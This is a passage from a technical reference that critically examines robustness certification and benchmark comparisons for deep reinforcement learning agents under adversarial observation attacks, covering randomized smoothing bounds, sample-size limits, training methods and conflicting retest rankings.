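| Ceiling for 100 copies | 0.1163 | 0.1163 | 0.0582 |

An agent can have a large radius and still play badly. In Pong, SADQN with noise loses every point, yet its radius is practically the same as that of S-DQN on an ordinary DQN, which scores 20.4.

CROP's zeros may come partly from the number of copies. With 100 copies, CROP can certify a positive radius only if the top two average scores differ by more than 24% of the whole range. With the 10,000 copies that Wu and colleagues used, the gap only has to exceed 2.4%. Sun and colleagues mention this difference in sample counts but don't say clearly which number they used for the CROP agents in their table.

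Wu and colleagues also use the radii to bound the total reward. For a given budget per step, their algorithm finds the actions an attacker could make the agent take in each state, follows every resulting branch of the game, and takes the lowest total reward. The game must be deterministic, and the number of branches can grow very quickly. For some agents, the bound equalled the reward under PGD over a wide range of budgets, so no attack with those budgets could have lowered the reward further than this ordinary one. But in Pong, the method gave non-zero bounds only for small budgets and small values of $\sigma$.

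### Why 100 copies cannot certify more than 1.16 sigma

The ceiling in the table follows directly from the formula. With $m = 100$ and 95% confidence, $\Delta = 0.122$. If all 100 copies vote for the same action, the winner's share is 1 and the runner-up's is 0, so

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1 - 0.122) = 1.16\,\sigma$$

The highest radii in Freeway (0.113) and RoadRunner (0.058) are 97% and 99% of this ceiling. The votes must have been nearly unanimous at almost every step, and the true radii could be much larger. Differences between agents close to the ceiling are weak evidence of which one is more robust.

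A better statistical method raises the ceiling on the certified radius without using more copies. Sun and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which works for averages of any bounded numbers. Cohen and colleagues, working on classifiers, used an exact calculation for yes-or-no votes, which gives $1.89\sigma$ from the same 100 unanimous votes. With Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 copies give $2.25\sigma$.

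The 95% confidence also applies to each step separately, so it allows about 125 wrong certificates over 2,500 steps. To be 95% confident that every step's radius is correct, a tester could divide the 5% chance of error by 2,500, which lowers the ceiling with Hoeffding's inequality to $0.73\sigma$.

Even a correct radius applies only to a vote over infinitely many noisy copies. Suppose the winning action's true share is 0.878, which gives a radius of $1.16\sigma$. A perturbation half that long can lower the share to 0.72. The action would still win an infinite vote, but if there are only two actions, an agent that uses five copies would pick the other one 14% of the time.

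### The certified agent is not the attacked one

Sun and colleagues' bounds on total reward assume one noisy copy per step, but the agents they attacked apparently combined five (S-DQN) or 100 (S-PPO).

The bound can't simply be carried over. An agent that combines $m$ copies receives the same perturbation $m$ times, once in each copy. Joined into one long vector, the repeated perturbations have a total length of $\sqrt{m}\,B$, and Kumar and colleagues' formula becomes

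$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\sqrt{m}\,B}{\sigma}\right)$$

For $p = 0.9$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $B = 0.05$, the guarantee is 0.78 with one copy, 0.56 with five and 0.0001 with 100. The guarantee drops because combining copies makes the agent less random, and the proof depends on that randomness. The agent with five copies may well be more robust in practice than the agent with one, but this proof can't establish that.

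To compare an attack with the published bounds, a tester should therefore attack the one-copy version, using the certified $\ell_2$ budgets. Sun and colleagues report no such test.

### When the sample is too small for the bound

Sun and colleagues certify the median reward under attack using a lower percentile of the reward without an attack. If $B/\sigma = 1$, for example, the median under attack can't be lower than the 16th percentile without one, because $\Phi(-1) = 0.16$. They play 1,000 games without an attack and read the bound from the sorted rewards, after a small correction for sampling error.

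In RoadRunner, where $\sigma = 0.05$, the required percentile soon becomes extremely low. The first and last columns below contain published figures, and the middle columns were calculated for this reference. The paper doesn't name the percentile it certifies, but its RoadRunner figures fit the median.

| Budget $B$ | Share of games below the required percentile | Expected number in 1,000 games | Published bound for S-DQN |
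|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14% | 136 | 32,215 |
| 0.10 | 1.8% | 18 | 25,097 |
| 0.15 | 0.1% | 1 | 21,123 |
| 0.20 | 0.002% | 0.02 | 18,067 |
| 0.25 | 0.00002% | 0.0002 | 18,001 |

At $B = 0.25$, the bound depends on the reward that only about one game in six million falls below. A sample of 1,000 games is far too small to estimate that reward. The last three published figures match a straight line between the two lowest rewards in the sample, 18,000 and 21,200, so the "certified" 18,001 is essentially the lowest reward in the sample.

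The lowest of 1,000 rewards gives a 95%-confidence lower bound only for percentiles of 0.3% or higher. This limits a median certificate to $B = 2.75\sigma$, or 0.137 in RoadRunner, so 1,000 games can't certify the three largest budgets in the table. Certifying the last one would take about 17 million games. Playing them one after another would take almost six years at the one-copy speed that Sun and colleagues measured in Pong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their percentile method, which can certify budgets only up to a maximum for each $\sigma$.

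By this reference's calculation, even the bound for $B = 0.10$ has a confidence of roughly 80% to 90% instead of 95%. Sun and colleagues correct the median for sampling error before they shift it, but the relevant sampling error is in the lower percentile.

The other tasks are less affected because $\sigma$ is larger. In Pong and Freeway, $B = 0.25$ is 2.5 standard deviations, just within the limit. On the Walker robot, the largest budget requires roughly the 5th percentile, which 1,000 episodes can estimate well. S-PPO's bound falls from 4,368 to 2,189 between the last two budgets, probably because the robot falls over in a few per cent of episodes even without an attack.

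### Reward certification by optimization

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2024) computes the bound by solving an optimization problem. It treats an attack as a change in how likely each possible episode is, and minimizes the average reward over all changes up to a certain size. This problem has infinitely many variables, but duality reduces it to a convex problem with two, which standard software solves quickly.

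The hockey-stick divergence measures the size of the change. For a chosen number $\lambda$, it adds up the amounts by which episodes' probabilities under attack exceed $\lambda$ times their original probabilities. For Gaussian noise, $B$ and $\sigma$ determine its value exactly. Suppose again that $p = 0.9$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $B = 0.05$. With $\lambda = 1$, the divergence is 0.20, so the chance of failure can rise from 0.10 to 0.30 and the guaranteed chance of success is 0.70. With the best choice, $\lambda = 1.68$, the divergence is 0.05. The chance of failure is then at most 1.68 × 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.22, which gives the same guarantee of 0.78 as Kumar and colleagues' formula.

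Mu and colleagues used 1,000 episodes to find the best values of the two variables and 10,000 new episodes to compute the bound with 99% confidence. They report that their bounds are higher than those from Kumar and colleagues' method as the budget grows, in Cartpole and especially in Freeway. The advantage shrinks as $\sigma$ increases, perhaps because the rewards then vary more and their average is harder to estimate. In Cartpole, their method took 0.016 seconds per budget, compared with 0.039 seconds for the older method.

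Any real gain must come from handling a finite sample better, for example by using a tighter confidence interval, because the worst-case guarantee can't be made stronger. For any distribution of rewards, there is a one-step game like Kumar and colleagues' in which an attacker lowers the average exactly to their bound, so with unlimited samples, no correct method that uses only the rewards, $B$ and $\sigma$ can certify more.

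The method may also have a flaw, because its optimization includes a condition that must hold for every reward the agent could get, but the published pseudocode checks it only on sampled episodes. Outcomes that never appear in 10,000 episodes can still have a probability of up to 0.05% at 99% confidence, and an attack with $B/\sigma = 2.5$ could raise this to 21%. Anyone who uses the method should put the game's lowest possible reward into the condition and check whether the advantage remains.

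Mu and colleagues extend the method to $\ell_1$ budgets, which limit the sum of all changes, and to attacks that alter the agent's actions. The $\ell_1$ version adds little for an agent with Gaussian noise. A perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm is never larger than its $\ell_1$ norm, so an $\ell_2$ certificate for $B$ already covers every attack with an $\ell_1$ budget of $B$.

### Training for a larger certificate

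CAMP (Wang et al., USENIX Security 2025) keeps the existing proof and changes how the agent is trained. Earlier policy-smoothing agents were trained on noisy observations, but not specifically to produce good certificates. CAMP adds a training loss related to the certified radius at each step, based on the idea that larger radii at single steps lead to a larger radius for the whole episode.

Wang and colleagues' algorithm trains a reference network alongside the main one, updating both with the new loss and keeping a separate store of past steps for each. It also uses a technique called policy imitation, which makes training more stable. In the best case across their tasks, they report a certified average reward twice that of earlier training methods.

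The guarantee for whole episodes helps explain why training can matter so much. A small improvement in play without an attack can multiply the certified chance of success. At $B/\sigma = 2.5$, for example, raising the chance of success without an attack from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the certified chance from 0.11 to 0.43. The new agent still needs its own attack tests, because we can't tell from a higher lower bound how far above it the true worst case lies.

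## Compare robustness claims from different papers and benchmarks

Most robustness claims are that a new defence keeps more reward under attack than an older one. The two rewards may come from different papers, or from one paper that retrained the older defence. Either way, much besides the defence can differ. For example, two retests, from 2024 and 2026, ranked the same three defences in opposite orders on the Walker robot.

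### Three defences in two retests

All three defences change how a PPO agent learns. SA, the method of the 2020 paper *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, penalizes the agent if a perturbation within the budget could substantially change its action probabilities. RADIAL trains on the worst loss such a perturbation could cause. WocaR steers the agent towards actions whose worst-case future reward is high. Sun and colleagues retrained all three to compare them with S-PPO, and Andam and colleagues retrained them to compare them with their own new methods. The table shows the rewards.

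| Robot | Defence | Retest | Clean | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | SA | 2024 | 4,329 | 2,376 | 2,747 | 718 |
| Walker | SA | 2026 | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| Walker | RADIAL | 2024 | 2,221 | 1,270 | 132 | 152 |
| Walker | RADIAL | 2026 | 3,114 | 543 | 792 | 824 |
| Walker | WocaR | 2024 | 4,110 | 1,950 | 2,916 | 2,067 |
| Walker | WocaR | 2026 | 6,403 | 185 | 257 | 284 |
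| Hopper | SA | 2024 | 2,772 | 1,107 | 1,087 | 1,463 |
| Hopper | SA | 2026 | 3,555 | 1,363 | 1,129 | 1,141 |
| Hopper | RADIAL | 2024 | 3,291 | 1,182 | 900 | 1,161 |
| Hopper | RADIAL | 2026 | 3,487 | 859 | 888 | 937 |
| Hopper | WocaR | 2024 | 3,652 | 1,111 | 1,112 | 1,331 |
| Hopper | WocaR | 2026 | 3,317 | 596 | 761 | 727 |

Judged by the lowest reward on Walker, WocaR came first in 2024, followed by SA and RADIAL. In 2026 RADIAL came first and WocaR last. WocaR also fell from first to last on Hopper. The set-ups differ in several ways:

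| | 2024 retest | 2026 retest |
|---|---|---|
| Budget per step, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.075 on both robots | 0.05 on Walker, 0.075 on Hopper |
| Agents trained | 15 per method | A search over training settings, with three seeds |
| Agent reported | The median | The best under attack |
| Learned attackers per agent | Not stated | 2,328 |
| Test episodes per attack | 50 | 1,000 |
| Average | Mean | Interquartile mean |
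| Simulator software cited | OpenAI Gym (2016) | Gymnasium (2025) |

The budget can't explain why WocaR's reward fell on Walker. If the observations are scaled in the same way, any perturbation allowed at 0.05 is also allowed at 0.075, so WocaR should have kept more reward under the smaller budget. Choosing the best agent instead of the median one should also have helped WocaR, since the best agent normally keeps more reward.

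The larger search for attackers probably explains part of the fall, but not all of it. On Hopper, where the budgets match, the lowest rewards of SA and RADIAL changed by less than 5% between the retests, while WocaR's fell by 46%. Better attackers alone would probably have lowered the other two defences' rewards as well.

The agents were different. On Walker, the 2026 WocaR agent earned a reward of 6,403 without an attack, while the 2024 agent earned 4,110. Andam and colleagues first picked agents with a high clean reward, then discarded those that did badly against 40 Robust Sarsa attackers, and ran the full test only on the rest. Selecting for high clean reward may have removed agents that had given up some of it for robustness.

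An interquartile mean leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the episodes, so it can differ greatly from the ordinary mean. WocaR's interquartile mean of 185 on Walker has a standard deviation of 1,907, so the agent must have done much better in some episodes. If it earned 185 in four fifths of its episodes and about 4,950 in the rest, it would match both published figures, but its ordinary mean would be about 1,140. The interquartile mean can also overstate an agent's performance. RaC-Radial, one of the new methods, has an interquartile mean of 4,849 on Walker under Robust Sarsa, with a standard deviation of 2,002. An agent that earned nothing in a fifth of its episodes and 4,849 in the others would have nearly the same figures and an ordinary mean of 3,879.

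Papers can use the same name for versions of a method with different components. Sun and colleagues estimated SA's penalty with noisy gradient steps (SGLD), while Andam and colleagues used proved bounds on the network's output. Sun and colleagues also tested PA-ATLA, which trains the agent alongside a PA-AD attacker, without the SGLD penalty that the original method included. They did this to measure what PA-ATLA achieves by itself, so their result is not evidence about the full method. In the 2026 retest, adding the SA penalty to WocaR raised its lowest reward on Walker from 185 to 4,444. Before treating the 2026 result as a refutation of WocaR's original claims, readers should check whether the original training code already had a similar penalty, in which case 4,444 is the fairer figure.

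The remaining explanations are the attackers, the training, the average and possibly the simulator version. Running the 2026 attackers on the 2024 agents would separate the effect of the attackers from the rest.

### Two Atari defences in RoadRunner

Changing only the attack budget can change how DQNs rank. Sun and colleagues attacked SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN in RoadRunner with ordinary PGD, for five episodes at each budget. We calculated the two approximate values from the published averages over three games.

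| Agent | Clean | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 46,680 | 28,580 | 3,240 | 780 | 100 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 39,620 | About 42,100 | About 24,100 | 15,500 | 620 |

SA-DQN plays better without an attack, RADIAL-DQN plays much better at budgets from 0.01 to 0.03, and both fail at 0.05. The 2020 paper that introduced SA-DQN used an Atari budget of 1/255, or 0.0039, which is less than half the smallest budget in the retest. An agent can be robust at 0.0039 and lose 93% of its reward at 0.02, so the retest extends the older result without contradicting it.

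The WocaR agent in these Atari tests was also trained differently from the original method. Sun and colleagues found its training unstable and started it from a trained RADIAL-DQN agent. At a budget of 0.01, it kept only 1,580 of its 32,480 points, far fewer than the agent it started from, so it is doubtful that the result represents WocaR at its best.

Results from different papers sometimes agree, but this doesn't always show that the agents or attacks were equally strong. In Freeway, RADIAL-DQN scored 20.0 under Sun and colleagues' PGD attack at a budget of 0.04, and the 2022 paper on a bootstrapped curriculum reported 19.9 for it under PGD at about the same budget. An agent can earn about as much by always moving up, so the two agents or attacks may still have differed in strength.

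### Do smoothed agents earn twice as much?

Sun and colleagues report that their smoothed agents earn on average 2.13 times as much reward as earlier robust agents under the strongest attack. This is the average of two ratios, 2.70 for DQNs and 1.58 for PPO agents. By this reference's calculation, both ratios come from the PA-AD results. The DQN ratio is the normalized reward of S-DQN built on RADIAL-DQN (0.669) divided by that of RADIAL-DQN alone (0.248). The PPO ratio is the reward of S-PPO trained with the SGLD penalty (0.604) divided by that of WocaR (0.383).

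For DQNs, the ratio depends heavily on the budget. The next table compares S-DQN on RADIAL-DQN with the best unsmoothed agent at each budget. The smoothed agent was attacked with S-PGD, and the others with ordinary PGD. The ratios were calculated for this reference.

| Budget | S-DQN on RADIAL-DQN | Best unsmoothed agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.928 | 0.947 | 1.0 |
| 0.02 | 0.932 | 0.770 | 1.2 |
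| 0.03 | 0.830 | 0.337 | 2.5 |
| 0.04 | 0.788 | 0.208 | 3.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.735 | 0.216 | 3.4 |

Smoothing gives no advantage over RADIAL-DQN at a perturbation size of 0.01, but at 0.04 the smoothed agent keeps almost four times as much reward. This difference between small and large perturbations is a more useful finding than a single factor of two, which hides it.

The PPO ratio compares two different training methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing. Sun and colleagues also trained agents using each method with and without smoothing, which allows a cleaner comparison. These are the lowest normalized rewards under four attacks, averaged over Walker and Hopper. ATLA trains the agent alongside an SA-RL attacker. The ratios were again calculated for this reference.

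| Training method | Without smoothing | As S-PPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.132 | 0.226 | 1.7 |
| SA with SGLD | 0.266 | 0.604 | 2.3 |
| RADIAL | 0.133 | 0.262 | 2.0 |
| WocaR | 0.342 | 0.531 | 1.6 |
| ATLA | 0.175 | 0.449 | 2.6 |
| PA-ATLA | 0.206 | 0.234 | 1.1 |

Smoothing helped every method, by a factor of 1.9 on average. This average supports the claim of "about twice" better than the published ratio of 1.58 does. But ordinary PPO with smoothing (0.226) did worse than WocaR without it (0.342). The best result came from combining smoothing with the SA penalty.

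The claim that S-PPO earns "twice the reward of earlier robust agents" shouldn't be read as twice the reward of the best unsmoothed agents available now. The strongest S-PPO agent had the SA penalty, but the WocaR and PA-ATLA agents it beat did not have it as an added component, and the 2026 retest found that adding this penalty can improve an unsmoothed agent enormously. On Hopper, at the same budget of 0.075, the strongest S-PPO agent kept 1,523 points in the 2024 test, while the best unsmoothed agent of 2026 kept 1,487 after a much larger search for attackers. These two scores use different averages and different ways of choosing the agent, so they don't show which agent is better.

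### Matched attacks or one attack for everyone

In the DQN tests, the smoothed agents faced attacks that included their noise, while the other agents faced ordinary attacks. Different attacks are appropriate here because the tests are meant to estimate how low a capable attacker could push each agent's reward. The attackers need to be equally capable, but their code can differ. Ordinary PGD follows the gradient of the network that chooses an unsmoothed agent's action, and S-PGD tries to do the same for a smoothed agent. Using ordinary PGD on both would have favoured smoothing, as S-DQN's results in Freeway showed.

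Using one attack for every agent is fair when the attack adapts to each agent automatically, as SA-RL does by training a new attacker against each complete agent. It is also fair when the question concerns an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, such as someone who prepared the perturbations on a different agent, but the result then applies only to that kind of attacker.

Even when each agent faces the attack suited to it, one attack may be stronger than the other. Researchers have studied PGD for years, while S-PGD is newer and may need more noise draws than were used. Any weakness in S-PGD makes the smoothed agents look more robust than they are. Ordinary PGD can likewise make an unsmoothed agent look too robust, because it may get stuck when the network's gradients are misleading.

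The safest way to compare agents is to run every suitable attack on each one and keep the lowest reward. Each attack should run until more effort stops lowering the reward, even if some attacks then take more steps than others. Sun and colleagues published both ordinary and smoothed results for S-DQN built on an ordinary DQN, but not for the version built on RADIAL-DQN, the source of the 2.70 figure.

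In the PPO tests, every agent faced ordinary attacks. To erase S-PPO's published advantage over WocaR, a better attack would have to lower the strongest S-PPO agent's normalized reward by 37%, from 0.604 to 0.383, without lowering WocaR's any further. Including the smoothing noise in the attack is unlikely to do this, since it never lowered the reward by more than about 6% in the eight comparisons on S-PPO described earlier. A larger search for learned attackers is more likely to erase the advantage, given that WocaR's lowest reward on Hopper fell by 46% between the two retests. Nobody has published a search of that size against a smoothed agent.

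### RoAd-RL and attacks that ignore the defence

A shared software library can remove many of these differences. RoAd-RL, which Mohan and colleagues released in June 2026, runs the same attacks and defences on any agent that fits its interface. Their benchmark covers 192 combinations of six agents, four attack conditions (including no attack) and eight defence conditions (including no defence). Each combination is run for 600 episodes, spread over five budgets from 0 to 0.05.

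The agents are trained with DQN, PPO or SAC, the last of which is a method for continuous actions. They land a spacecraft in LunarLander, where the observation has eight numbers, or drive in Highway, where 25 numbers describe the traffic. The attacks are FGSM, PGD and JSMA, the last of which changes only the most influential numbers in the observation. All the defences process the observation before it reaches the trained agent, so none requires retraining.

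The table gives the area under the curve of reward against budget (1 means no loss), averaged over the three attacks. The averages were calculated for this reference from the published areas. The table omits the two PPO agents because their areas are a poor measure of robustness, for the reasons given earlier.

| Agent | No defence | Temporal smoothing | Gaussian noise | Attack detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
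| LunarLander, DQN | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.78 | −2.02 |
| LunarLander, SAC | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.68 | −0.67 |
| Highway, DQN | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Highway, SAC | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.16 |

Temporal smoothing averages the last three observations. Mohan and colleagues write that it "consistently achieves strong performance". Their best example is the LunarLander SAC agent under PGD, where it raised the area from 0.590 to 0.752. But it made no difference on average for the DQN in the same task, and it reduced the Highway SAC agent's reward by almost half. That loss was nearly the same under all three attacks, so the defence itself must have caused it. The average shows roughly where the other cars were a moment ago, which may be too late for this agent.

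Gaussian noise, the defence that RoAd-RL calls randomized smoothing, did not raise the area for any of these four agents under any attack. This is only weak evidence about randomized smoothing in general, because the agents had not trained with noise.

The temporal-smoothing result also has a deeper problem. RoAd-RL alters the observation first, then applies the defence, then runs the agent:

$$\text{observation} \rightarrow \text{attack} \rightarrow \text{defence} \rightarrow \text{agent}$$

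The order is realistic, but the attack receives only the agent's network and the observation, so its gradient ignores the defence. The paper describes no attack that accounts for the defence. Testing a smoothed agent with ordinary PGD is the same mistake.

For example, suppose the budget is 0.05 and the best direction for one number in the observation changes from step to step, so an ordinary attack adds +0.05, then −0.05, then +0.05. After averaging, the number changes by only about +0.017. An attacker who knows about the averaging can add +0.05 three times in a row, which changes the averaged number by the full +0.05. Temporal smoothing therefore only limits how quickly an attacker can reverse the change, since switching from +0.05 to −0.05 now takes three steps. It doesn't reduce the largest change an attacker can cause. A defence-aware attack would compute its gradient at the averaged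 observation and plan a few steps ahead.

The gain from 0.590 to 0.752 may disappear under such an attack, or some of it may remain because slow perturbations are less flexible. To find out, a tester could wrap the moving average and the network into one agent and run the attack on it, which doesn't require rewriting the library.

*Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) filters each observation in three ways and averages the results. One filter adds random noise, one is an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce clean observations), and one uses principal component analysis to keep only the main patterns in the data. FGSM lowered a Highway DQN's reward from 30.63 to 5.87. Each filter alone raised it only to between 6.57 and 7.15, but averaging all three raised it to 18.38. The attack again used the gradient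 of the bare network. An attacker who knew about the filters could differentiate through all three, so the 18.38 measures robustness only against an attacker who doesn't know about them.

Two of RoAd-RL's attack settings also affect its results. Its default PGD takes ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so an input value reaches the edge of its budget only if every step moves it in the same direction. This may be why one-step FGSM did more damage than PGD to the LunarLander DQN, with an area of 0.793 for FGSM and 0.848 for PGD. Mohan and colleagues conclude that a single step is enough to change this agent's decisions, but when a one-step attack beats a multi-step one, that is also a standard sign that the multi-step attack is weak.

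The choice of norm also affects the comparison. RoAd-RL bounds attacks in the $\ell_\infty$ norm for agents with discrete actions and in the $\ell_2$ norm for agents with continuous actions, but uses the same budget values for both. In Highway, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 allows a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to $0.05 \times \sqrt{25} = 0.25$, five times the budget for attacking the SAC agent. The SAC agent's perfect score without a defence may partly reflect this smaller budget.

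The published table contains 126 of the 192 combinations. It omits the 48 without an attack, which would show directly how much each defence reduces the agent's performance in normal use.

### The rankings of September 2026

Andam and colleagues, by contrast, tested only eight training methods but used new attackers for every agent. Three of the methods are their own, from a family called RaC ("robustness as a constraint"). Earlier methods give the robustness penalty a fixed weight, whereas RaC raises the weight when an estimate of the agent's worst-case performance breaks a chosen limit and lowers it otherwise. The table gives the lowest reward under the three types of attack.

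| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 3,796 | 1,129 | 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,802 | 1,074 | 3,866 |
| RADIAL | 4,028 | 859 | 543 |
| RADIAL with SA | 4,614 | 1,054 | 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 3,728 | 1,487 | 4,644 |
| WocaR | −89 | 596 | 185 |
| WocaR with SA | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 4,670 | 1,157 | 1,603 |

Adding the SA penalty helped both RADIAL and WocaR on every robot and under every type of attack. Plain WocaR came last on all three robots. The top of the ranking was much less consistent. RaC-Radial came first on Hopper and Walker but seventh on HalfCheetah, behind plain RADIAL and plain SA.

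The RaC methods also had more chances to do well, because Andam and colleagues tried RaC-SA and RaC-Radial with tolerances of 10%, 20% and 50%. The tolerance limits the estimated share of reward the agent may lose under attack. In each environment, the published RaC-SA results match the tolerance with the highest reward under Robust Sarsa, which was 50% on HalfCheetah, 20% on Hopper and 10% on Walker. A poorly chosen tolerance can greatly reduce the reward. On HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial earned a reward of 4,680 under Robust Sarsa at 20% but only 888 at 10%.

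By this reference's count, the published search grids allow 48 combinations of RaC settings for each choice of the policy's learning rates, but eight for SA or RADIAL. Since Andam and colleagues report the agent that performs best under attack, a larger grid gives a method an advantage even if it is no better on average. The large differences on Walker, such as 401 for SA against 3,866 for RaC-SA, probably have another cause as well. Small differences, such as 1,157 against 1,151 on Hopper, are not evidence that one method is better.

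These rankings can't be combined with RoAd-RL's because the two benchmarks share no task or defence, and one tests filters for already trained agents while the other tests training methods. Doing well in the 2026 tests is also stronger evidence of robustness, because those attackers were trained against the agent being tested, whereas RoAd-RL's attacks didn't take the defence into account. Neither benchmark includes an agent trained for randomized smoothing, so their results don't show how S-DQN or S-PPO would rank today.

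### The lack of a common standard

In their 2025 survey, Wu and colleagues conclude that the field still lacks a unified standard for evaluating robustness, which prevents fair comparisons between defences. Most of the studies they review use their own tasks and a few particular attacks. They also criticize the focus on reward, since users may care just as much about safety limits, computation use and response time. For example, in the ensemble experiment, FGSM raised the share of Highway episodes with a collision from 0.03 to 0.50, which matters more for a car than the loss of 25 points of reward.

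RoAd-RL addresses this problem by standardizing the budgets, seeds and file formats. But a fixed list of attacks isn't enough, because a new defence may happen to block everything on the list. A good standard would fix the task version, the norm, the budgets, the number of trained agents and the kind of average. It would also require testers to use the strongest attack they could adapt to each defence, and to record how hard they tried.

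### A procedure for comparing two claims

Until such a standard exists, readers have to check each pair of claims themselves. The steps below use two results from the same research group. In the first, from 2025, FGSM cut a Highway DQN's reward by 81%. In the second, from RoAd-RL, a Highway DQN under FGSM had an area of 0.969, a loss of about 3%.

1. Express both claims in the same quantity. The first is a reward at one budget, while the second is an average over budgets up to 0.05. If straight lines connect the five budgets, the largest one has a weight of 25% in the area. Even if the agent lost nothing at the smaller budgets, it must have kept at least 88% of its reward at 0.05, because $1 - 0.031/0.25 = 0.876$. The results are therefore very different even after conversion.
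2. Check the task. Both agents drive in the same simulator, observe 25 numbers and choose from a few discrete actions. But the first earned 30.63 without an attack, while the second never averaged more than 19.1 over 200 training episodes. The reward scale, the traffic or the length of the episodes may differ.
3. Check the agents. Both are DQNs trained with the same software library, one for 6,000 episodes and the other for 4,087. They are two separate agents, and neither paper shows how much the results vary between training runs.
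4. Check the budget and its norm. The 2025 paper gives no number for $\epsilon$. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the attack was ten times as large as RoAd-RL's or the same size.
5. Check whether each attack suits its agent. Neither agent has a defence in these two results, so FGSM on the bare network is appropriate for both, though it is a weak attack.
6. Check the averages and the role of luck. The first result covers 100 episodes, and the drop of about 25 points is more than ten times its standard error, so chance can't explain it.
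7. Ask whether the remaining differences could reverse the conclusion. If they all work against a claim and it still holds, the comparison is useful despite them. Here, a larger budget in 2025 could account for the whole difference.

The two results don't contradict each other, but we can't tell from them which agent is more robust. Running both saved agents through the same FGSM code at several budgets would settle this. We can't compare the defences either, because the ensemble recovered about half of a large loss, while RoAd-RL's Highway DQN had lost only 3%, so temporal smoothing had almost nothing to recover.
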